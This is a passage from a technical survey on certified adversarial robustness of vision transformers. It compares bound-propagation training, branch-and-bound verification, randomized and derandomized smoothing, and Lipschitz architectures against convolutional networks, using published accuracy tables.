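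A certified loss can overestimate the worst-case loss, whereas the loss in adversarial training can underestimate it. A very loose bound gives the optimizer little guidance at first. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that the original IBP method raised the radius gradually, over hundreds of epochs, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the certified one. They also note that IBP still underlies the best certified training methods, despite being relatively loose. A plausible reason is that training can find weights for which IBP is much tighter than it is for ordinary weights.

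CROWN-IBP computes the ranges inside the network with IBP, then runs one backward pass from the output to get linear bounds. The backward pass takes more computation with more classes, because it must bound the true class's lead over each other class. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed that dependence with loss fusion, which treats the sum inside the logarithm of the cross-entropy loss as the network's single output and bounds it directly. On CIFAR-10, an epoch for a seven-layer convolutional network took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with linear bounds, and 33 with linear bounds and loss fusion. At the same batch size on Tiny-ImageNet, the version without fusion ran out of memory.

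Xu and colleagues' software library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically for any network built from operations it supports, much as standard software derives gradients. They used it to train a transformer on certified bounds, though for text rather than images. The model had one layer, four heads and a hidden size of 64, with ReLU in the feed-forward block and no division in the layer normalization. It classified the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2, with at most 32 tokens per input. The attacker could replace up to six words with near-synonyms from a fixed list.

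| Transformer | Accuracy, no substitutions (%) | Verified, 1 substitution (%) | Verified, 6 substitutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, IBP bounds | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary training, linear bounds | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Trained on IBP bounds | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Trained on IBP and linear bounds | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 3.5 points and raises the share of examples that IBP can verify from almost nothing to over 76%. Linear bounds add only 0.8 points, but that is larger than the spread of 0.2 to 0.3 points over five training runs. The transformer did about as well as an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, which reached 76.6% with the same training, so attention did not prevent certified training at this size.

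There are two reasons not to expect the same result for a vision transformer. The network has only one attention layer, so the ranges cannot compound from one attention layer to the next. Its perturbations also replace each word with one from a short list of substitutes with similar embeddings, while an l-infinity perturbation can change every pixel independently.

It is also unclear how the trained transformer keeps its bounds tight. Training could make the attention scores nearly independent of the input, so that every token gets an almost fixed weight. If the scores were known to within ±0.01, the output range in the 64-token example would shrink from 0.67–1.48 to 0.98–1.02. But such a layer would mix tokens much like a spatial MLP, whose mixing weights are fixed. Xu and colleagues do not report how much the trained model's attention weights varied between inputs.

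More recent methods combine certified and adversarial training. SABR runs an attack to find an adversarial input and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole permitted region. MTL-IBP adds the certified and adversarial losses with adjustable weights. Neither method's loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so after training a separate verifier has to check whether each image can be certified.

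### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

When the bounds on the whole region are too loose to certify an image, a verifier can use branch and bound, which picks a value inside the network, splits its range in two and bounds each half separately. The image is robust if the correct class wins in every part. The verifier can split any undecided part again, until all parts succeed or time runs out.

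ReLU is the classic case for splitting. A verifier must relax a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, but the function is exactly linear on either side of zero, so one split at zero removes the error at that unit. The operations in attention stay curved after any number of splits, though the error shrinks. Splitting the range −0.2 to 0.2 at zero reduces the largest gap between the exponential and its upper linear bound from 0.020 to about 0.005, and splitting one factor of a product halves the largest gap between its linear bounds. The number of parts can double with each round of splitting, reaching 1,024 after ten.

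*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split ranges for any of these operations. Before verification, GenBaB computes good splitting points for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. This took 746 seconds for a vision transformer and is needed only once per model. To choose which value to split next, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much each split would improve the result. It also adjusts the bounds on each product, which has two equally tight lower planes and two equally tight upper planes. Any mixture of the two lower planes or of the two upper planes is also valid, so the verifier can search for the mixtures that give the best final bound.

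Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers with one or two layers, three or six heads, and ReLU instead of GELU. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training at an l-infinity radius of 1/255, without an IBP loss, and verified them at the same radius. Before the test, they removed every image that CROWN, a standard linear method, could already verify and every image on which a PGD attack succeeded. They then kept at most 100 images per network and allowed 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images verified.

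| Layers | Heads | Images left | DeepT | Linear bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLU only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB verifies between 73% and 90% of the remaining images. These shares are not certified accuracies, because they exclude easy images, images that the network misclassifies and images on which an attack succeeds. This filtering also makes the methods without splitting look worse than they would on a random sample. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepT, a verifier designed for transformers, uses the fact that softmax weights sum to one. DeepT still verifies at most one image per network here, so that constraint alone does not make up for the lack of splitting on these harder images.

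Almost all of the gain comes from splitting ReLU units. Also splitting the attention products, exponentials and divisions verifies only one or two more images per network. Attention may contribute little of the looseness in networks this shallow, or splitting its operations may be an inefficient way to remove it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that transformers with the usual GELU would be harder to verify. On dense CIFAR-10 networks with GELU, splitting raised the number of verified images from 44 to 82 out of 100 for four layers of 100 units, but only from 27 to 39 for four layers of 500.

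The annual verification competition VNN-COMP has also tested tools on vision transformers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists, for most of the listed benchmark instances numbered 158 to 198. Nearly all of them have a time from only one tool, usually between 54 and 62 seconds. At that speed, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in sequence would take about a week. At GenBaB's 300-second limit, it could take up to 35 days.

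How a network was trained can affect verification results as much as the choice of verifier. With interval bounds alone, the text transformer of Xu and colleagues went from 0.6% to 76.6% verified after certified training. Adding even a weak IBP loss to adversarial training could make a benchmark network much easier to verify, so verifiers cannot be compared fairly using results from two benchmarks whose networks were trained differently.

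### Exact verification with sparsemax

Splitting narrows the gap between the bound and the true answer, but it never closes the gap entirely in ordinary attention, because the exponential always needs a relaxation. Liao and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1, as they do in softmax. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

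Sparsemax is linear within each region of inputs that gives the same tokens non-zero weight, so an optimizer can represent it exactly with binary variables and a few equations. Multiplying queries by keys adds quadratic constraints. Solving the full problem gives the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas a relaxation gives only a lower bound on that perturbation's size. Liao and colleagues also replaced the division in layer normalization with a learned scale.

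This is hard to apply to images because it needs so many variables. The encoding sorts each token's scores with a grid of binary variables, one for every pair of positions. With 64 tokens, this takes 4,096 variables per token and 262,144 per head. Liao and colleagues use interval bounds, which typically confine each sparsemax output to about a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and search outward from the original input in thin shells. Together, these made solving about ten times faster.

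They applied the method to lane-departure warning, where a network predicts from recent driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. The sparsemax transformers were generally more accurate than dense networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. Since the radii are exact, looser bounds for attention cannot explain the lower robustness. But these are small networks for time series, and vision transformers may behave differently.

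*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also searches for the largest radius at which a prediction provably holds, for transformers of the kind used in text classification.

### The gap in the evidence for images

GenBaB verified vision transformers that had not been trained on propagated bounds, while Xu and colleagues used such bounds to train a transformer for a task other than image classification. Neither paper reports the certified accuracy of a vision transformer trained on propagated bounds, which is needed for a direct comparison with convolutional networks.

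Xu and colleagues do report such figures for convolutional networks. The table gives the network with the highest verified accuracy on each dataset. Accuracies are in percent, and the ImageNet images are reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Network | l-infinity radius | No attack | Under PGD attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer convolutional network | 8/255 | 46.3 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
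| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 1/255 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | WideResNet | 1/255 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

On CIFAR-10, verified accuracy is only 2.3 points below accuracy under attack, even though the certificates come from plain IBP. Training on bounds has therefore removed most of the looseness in the bounds, but it has also greatly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. By contrast, GenBaB could neither verify nor refute 7 to 20 of the images it tested for each vision transformer, even after minutes of splitting.

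The radius in the CIFAR-10 row is eight times the one that Shi and colleagues used for vision transformers, but l2 certificates allow a comparison with a convolutional network at a closer radius. The smaller LipNeXt has certificates for 45.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 108/255, and these also hold for every l-infinity change of up to 1.9/255. This essentially convolutional network therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 45.9% at the radius of the GenBaB experiments, without a per-image search.

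A fair comparison of vision transformers and convolutional networks would require training both on bounds with the same data and radius and verifying both with the same tool. Tuning would matter too. Kaulen and colleagues systematically searched the settings of existing methods and often found better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than the original papers had reported. They also found that recent progress had been smaller than those papers claimed, especially at larger radii. A vision transformer trained with settings tuned for convolutional networks could therefore do worse for reasons that have little to do with attention.

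## Smoothing pretrained transformers, and certificates against patches

Lipschitz methods and bound propagation both have to bound how much an attention layer's output can change when its input changes. Randomized smoothing avoids this because its certificate depends only on how often the classifier gives the same answer for noisy copies of an image. Certificates against patch attacks, where the attacker controls one small square of the image, can also be based on vote counts. Large pretrained transformers do well in both settings.

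### A radius from a vote share

If at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies votes for the winning class, the other classes together hold at most $1-p$. The smoothing formula then reduces to

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the winning class's share of predictions under noise is at least 0.9. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so the certified l2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

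A classifier with a flat decision boundary shows why the radius cannot be larger in general. If the boundary lies 0.64 from the image, 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side. If an attacker moves the image 0.64 towards the boundary, only half of them do, so the correct class loses its majority. No classifier that gets 90% of the noisy copies right can lose its majority over a shorter distance.

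The proof limits how fast the winner's vote share $p$ can fall. Moving the image by a distance $d$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $d/\sigma$, whatever the network computes. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the votes. Smoothing therefore gives $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, but it does not give one for the network itself. The bound holds despite the unbounded slope of dot-product attention, and it does not depend on layer normalization or residual connections.

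Nobody can compute the true vote share of a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower bound from a finite sample, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. With a failure probability of 0.001, a lower bound of 0.9 requires about 9,090 votes out of 10,000. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies gives a lower bound of only 0.933, which limits the radius at σ = 0.5 to 0.75.

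### Denoising once before classifying

Certifying a large radius requires strong noise. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to each colour value is half the range from black to white. The noise added to a 224 × 224 image has an l2 norm of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the example. A transformer trained on clean images does badly on images this noisy.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together act as a single base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images and normally used to generate new ones.

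1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Match the noise to the diffusion model. The model expects an image multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha$, so the method chooses the setting with $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with a pretrained vision transformer.
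5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes, and compute the radius from the lower bound on the winner's share.

The σ in step 2 is on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1. A σ of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 1 on this scale, so α is 0.5 and the scaling factor is 0.71.

Diffusion models usually generate images in hundreds of small steps, adding a little new noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that this makes sharper images but worse inputs for a classifier, because the model adds details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image with far less computation.

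Denoising with a sampler that adds no new noise works better than denoising in a single step. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the sampler raised a vision transformer's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

The range of noise levels used to train the denoiser matters more. With a denoiser trained only on σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 transformer reached 60.1% accuracy at that noise level, compared with 72.3% with one trained on the full range. This helps explain why a general diffusion model beats the earlier denoisers, which learned one noise level at a time.

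### Certified accuracy and cost on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-L, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer, without retraining either. BEiT-L alone has a standard accuracy of 88.6%. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 random images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The radius 0 column shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack.

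| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the sample size. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.9993 and the radius is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Even a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5 can be certified only if at most three of the 10,000 copies disagree.

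Papers usually report the best entry in each column, here 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%. No single classifier achieves all five, because σ must be fixed before anyone knows which radius will matter. The classifier that reaches 71.1% at radius 0.5 has zero certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

*Denoised Smoothing* reached 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and the best network trained specifically for smoothing reached 57%. At radius 1, the diffusion-based method of Carlini and colleagues led such networks by about 10 points. That lead disappeared by radius 1.5, and at radius 3.0 the best of these networks, an ensemble, reached 23.4% and the diffusion-based method 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model sometimes adds features of the wrong class to very noisy images.

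Deterministic certificates are far behind smoothing at radius 1, where the largest LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues certifies 22.4%, but they cannot fail by chance. Carlini and colleagues follow the earlier sampling procedure without restating its failure probability. Two later papers that use their pipeline, by Sun and colleagues and by Hedayatnia and colleagues, set it at 0.001. At that level, the expected number of invalid radii among 1,000 certificates is at most one.

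The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A real system samples perhaps 100 copies and abstains if a statistical test cannot tell the top two classes apart. Because the sample is finite, the system can occasionally disagree with the ideal vote, even within the certified radius.

The computation is slow. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32 on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch, or over four hours if it is for each copy. Even at eight minutes per image, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take nine months on one processor.

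Smaller networks reduce the computation needed for smoothing only to a limited extent. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original smoothing procedure takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the full ImageNet validation set. The number of samples required also makes smoothing impractical for large vision-language models, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

*RRISE* tries to avoid the sampling by training a second network to predict the vote shares. It then corrects the predicted radii with conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to set a safety margin. Such guarantees generally hold on average over inputs that resemble the calibration examples, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

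### What the transformer contributes

Smoothing works with any classifier, so good results with a transformer may have little to do with attention. Carlini and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 experiments that allow a rough comparison. They put the same diffusion model in front of an 87-million-parameter vision transformer, pretrained on a much larger dataset, and a 36-million-parameter convolutional network, trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the best σ for each radius.

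| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Transformer | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Convolutional, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the transformer leads by 5 to 7 points, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to its greater tolerance of errors left by denoising. Fine-tuning shrinks the lead to about 2 points at the smaller radii and reverses it at the larger ones. The transformer also had more parameters and more training data, so its advantage probably has little to do with its architecture. Smoothing lets transformers use this pretraining and still get a certificate.

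Smoothing also lets people adapt the attention weights freely. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes a standard vision transformer on denoised ImageNet images by adding small trainable matrices to the query and value projections. A Lipschitz method would have to bound the spectral norms of those matrices after every update. With smoothing, they can take any value, though a bad choice reduces the votes for the correct class.

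Certified accuracy still depends on the proof used to turn noise into a radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two certificates for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. One comes from ordinary Gaussian smoothing and the other from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a small change in the input can alter a randomized output. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, 81.6% and 81.1%, but at radius 0.05 smoothing certified 75.8% of the images and the privacy-based certificate only 51.7%.

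### Results from 2025

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest ImageNet scores among recent denoising methods. Its classifier is the base version of BEiT-v2, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, less than a third as many as BEiT-L.

Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier to handle the error that denoising leaves. After one denoising step, the image equals the original plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the classifier on random examples of this error. Their method instead draws random noise, changes it by one gradient step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, denoises the result and trains the classifier on the denoised image. Certification still uses purely random noise, so the proof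 does not change.

The table compares this with the unmodified pipeline and ordinary fine-tuning, using the certified accuracies (in percent) that Hedayatnia and colleagues report.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on difficult noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

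They tested their method on only 100 ImageNet images, so each score has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points. The 74% at radius 0.5 is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images without fine-tuning. The steady improvement across radii is better evidence that the training helps, especially the 7-point gains over ordinary fine-tuning at 1.5 and 3.0.

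Another line of work tries to choose σ separately for each image. This is unsafe by itself, because an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant within the certified region. They smooth a separate network that picks σ, certify its choice by voting, and then certify the class with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They split the failure probability of 0.001 equally between the two steps.

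The following ImageNet results, in percent, use the same BEiT-L transformer as Carlini and colleagues, with a convolutional ResNet-50 to choose σ.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image, no fine-tuning | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1 for every image, no fine-tuning | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen for each image, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

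Sun and colleagues emphasize relative gains of 9% to 17% over the best earlier method with variable noise. But compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, their method is worse at every radius up to 1.5, and its only gain is the 17.0% at radius 2. It suits someone who needs a single classifier for both small and large radii. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

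Two other papers report gains on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu et al., 2025) analyses multi-step denoising as a sequence of differentially private mechanisms, so that the denoising can adapt to the image at each step. It reports that this can improve both ordinary and certified accuracy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trains one model to denoise and classify in a single pass. It reports certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, with 85 times less compute at inference. If that saving holds up, it matters more in practice than a few points of accuracy, though each certificate still needs thousands of passes.

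### Voting against a patch

An attacker with a printed sticker can arbitrarily change the pixels it covers, but no others. Turning a 32 × 32 square from black to white changes the image by about 55 in l2 norm, far more than any radius in the tables above, although the square covers only 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Patch certificates therefore use a different threat model, in which the attacker may set every pixel in one $m \times m$ square, anywhere in the image, to any value.

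*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) built on derandomized smoothing, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi that classifies many ablations of an image, which are copies with almost everything masked. Each ablation keeps one vertical column of pixels, typically 19 wide, wrapping from the right edge to the left where necessary. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 ablations, one for each starting position. The method outputs the class predicted for the most ablations.

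A column of width $b$ can overlap the patch only if it starts inside the patch or at most $b-1$ pixels to its left. That gives

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

columns, or 50 for a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel columns. In the worst case, the attacker switches all 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up and closes the lead by 100. The prediction is certified if the lead is more than $2\Delta$.

Suppose 150 columns vote for "dog" and 40 for "cat", a lead of 110. After the worst attack, "dog" still wins by 100 to 90. With 140 votes against 50, the attack could reverse the result, so the image gets no certificate. The same count also covers other patch sizes, and a lead of 110 certifies the image against every patch up to 36 pixels wide.

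The other 174 columns contain none of the patch, so the attack doesn't change the classifier's inputs or votes for them. The certificate needs no bound on attention, because it assumes the worst-case vote for every column that the patch touches. Unlike Gaussian smoothing, the method evaluates all the ablations, so it has no sampling error or failure probability.

### Dropping the masked tokens

The method needs a classifier that can recognize an object from a narrow strip. Attention can connect all the visible tokens in one layer, while a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring positions over many layers and has to process the masked pixels too.

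A transformer can also skip the masked area, because attention works with any number of tokens. Salman and colleagues add the position vectors, drop every token whose patch is fully masked, and pass the rest to the attention layers. Dropping these tokens hardly changes accuracy.

With 16 × 16 patches, a 19-pixel column usually touches two of the 14 columns of tokens, so 28 of the 196 tokens remain. This cuts the computation in the feed-forward layers by a factor of 7 and the computation for comparing tokens in attention by a factor of 49. A convolutional network applies its filters to the whole grid, including the masked part.

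The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for columns of width 19 and the time to classify 1,024 images. The patch sizes are shares of the image area.

| Base classifier | Parameters | No attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22M | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
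| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126M | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

ViT-S is more accurate than the similarly sized ResNet-50 in every column and almost 11 times as fast. Most of the speed comes from dropping tokens. An ordinary ViT-S takes 0.4 seconds for 1,024 images, so 224 full passes would take about 90 seconds instead of 14. ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds, and its smoothed version takes about 150 seconds, as expected for 224 full passes.

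The gap in certified accuracy partly comes from the column width. Levine and Feizi had used 19-pixel columns, and ResNet-50 needs wider ones. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified it with 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy against the 2% patch rose from 18% to 27%, cutting the transformer's lead from 13 points to about 6. That is still a substantial lead for networks of similar size that both started from pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10 the lead is smaller, at 63.8% to 59.0% against 4 × 4 patches.

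Widening the columns to 37 pixels at test time raises ViT-B's accuracy on unattacked images from 69.3% to 73.2% and leaves its certified accuracy against the 2% patch almost unchanged at 38.2%. An ordinary ViT-B reaches 81.8% on unattacked images, so the certified model is still more than 8 points less accurate on them.

To save more time, Salman and colleagues also use only every tenth column. ViT-B then takes 3.2 seconds for 1,024 images, about five times as long as one pass through an ordinary ResNet-50, and certifies 36.9% against the 2% patch. The 36.9% may be slightly too high, because they assume the patch touches at most five of the remaining columns. If the starting positions are 0, 10 and so on up to 220, a patch at the left edge touches six, because two columns wrap around from the right. The required lead would then be more than 12 of the 23 votes instead of more than 10.

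The certificate covers only a single square patch. A faint change spread over the whole image touches every column, so the vote count gives no guarantee against it, however small its l2 norm. Two separate 32-pixel patches could touch 100 columns, and certifying against both would require a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224.

Later patch defences include PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier, and ViP, which uses vision transformers both to detect patches and to recover the correct class. *CertMask* (2025) seeks the most efficient set of masks that covers every possible patch location. Masking one region leaves most of the image visible, so the masked image is much easier to classify than a 19-pixel column.

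## Why certifiable transformers trail convolutional networks

The table lists deterministic certificates on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255. The networks in the last seven rows were designed as convolutional networks, except LipNeXt, which is a close relative. "Generated images" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Attention | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
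|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 | 41M in *LipShift*, 4M in *CertViT* | No | 75.1 | 33.1 |
| OLSA transformer | One-Lipschitz | Not reported | No | Not reported | 56.6 |
| Spatial MLP, linear feed-forward block | None | Not reported | No | Not reported | 63.3 |
| LipShiFT | None | 49M | No | 71.8 | 63.2 |
| LipShiFT | None | 49M | Yes | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks, width 128 | None | 5M | No | 78.7 | 64.4 |
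| LiResNet, 12 blocks, width 256 | None | Not reported | No | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, width 512 | None | 49M | No | 81.3 | 66.9 |
| BRONet | None | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| BRONet | None | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | None | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt | None | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 |

The OLSA transformer has certificates at the standard radius, but for fewer images than convolutional networks trained on the same real images. The gap is 8 to 14 percentage points. Brau and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, "no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to the convolutional models", which is slightly too strong if read literally.

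Hu and colleagues compare the transformers with a LiResNet of width 256, for which they list scores of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100. Elsewhere in the same paper, those are the scores for width 512, and width 256 gets 66.3% and 37.8%. With this correction, the OLSA transformer trails the LiResNet of equal size by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on CIFAR-100, and the best spatial MLP trails it by 3.0 and 1.3.

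The weak networks fall short in different ways. CertViT certifies only 44% of the images it classifies correctly. LipShiFT certifies 88%, about the same share as LipNeXt and BRONet, but it classifies fewer images correctly than they do. Its certificates may also overstate its robustness because of the dropout factor. LipShiFT has no attention, so attention can't explain its weaker results. Without the OLSA transformer's ordinary accuracy, we can't tell which pattern it follows.

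### Loose bounds on residual connections and attention

The clearest evidence concerns residual connections and comes from convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet and conventional residual networks with the same width and loss. Each conventional block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ contains two convolutions with an activation between them, so the only available Lipschitz bound is $1 + K$. With 12 blocks, the conventional network reaches 60.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.3 points below LiResNet. As depth increases from 6 to 18 blocks, its certified accuracy stays between 60.0% and 60.3%, while LiResNet's rises from 65.5% to 66.6%.

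A loose residual bound therefore lowers certified accuracy even without attention. The table compares the certified accuracy, in percent, of these two networks and the transformers of the same depth and width.

| Residual connections | Dataset | Transformer design | Convolutional design | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 3.4 |
| Linear | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 3.0 |
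| Ordinary | CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 5.1 |
| Linear | CIFAR-100 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 1.3 |

Linear residuals add 6.3 points to the convolutional design on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100. The transformer design gains 6.7 and 8.1 points, but its change also replaces attention with fixed mixing weights. If linear residuals add as much to the transformer as to the convolutional design, they account for nearly all of the transformer's gain on CIFAR-10 and about half of it on CIFAR-100.

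One result suggests that residual bounds don't explain the whole gap. If they did, making either of a transformer block's two residual connections linear should help by a similar amount. Replacing attention with a spatial MLP gained 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, while replacing the feed-forward block gained 0.7. Attention seems to hurt performance beyond the effect of its residual connection, unless training had already made the feed-forward branches so weak that their bounds hardly mattered.

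Hu and colleagues conjecture that attention trails convolution because its Lipschitz bounds are looser. A convolution has an exact Lipschitz constant, while most known bounds on Lipschitz attention are far from tight. Hu and colleagues call attention a bigger bottleneck than the skip connection and say that none of the alternatives they tried, including L2 attention, was competitive, but they report scores only for OLSA.

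The number of tokens may contribute to the gap, but the experiments cannot test this. The bound for L2 attention grows on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ with the number of tokens $n$, so token count would be a likely cause in a network built on L2 attention. OLSA is designed to have a constant of 1, so more tokens can hurt it only indirectly, if holding the constant at 1 forces a weaker response. LiResNet's first layer turns the images of every dataset into a 16 × 16 grid, so if the transformers kept that layer, they had 256 tokens throughout. The CertViT results on ImageNet do not show the effect of token count either, since the bound rose from 10.9 to 1,720 between two models with the same 196 tokens and different widths.

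An attention layer whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with the token count may be possible. Furuya and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 conference submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, that derives such a layer from convex gradient flows. If a transformer with that layer still trailed convolutional networks by about 10 points, token count would not explain the gap.

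### Missing layer normalization

Hu and colleagues give the loss of layer normalization as one of two main reasons their Lipschitz transformers perform poorly, and note that removing it from ordinary transformers may seriously reduce accuracy. But LiResNet and LipNeXt have no normalization layers either. LiResNet learns one multiplier per channel and divides each residual branch by the square root of the number of blocks, two techniques from earlier work on training without normalization.

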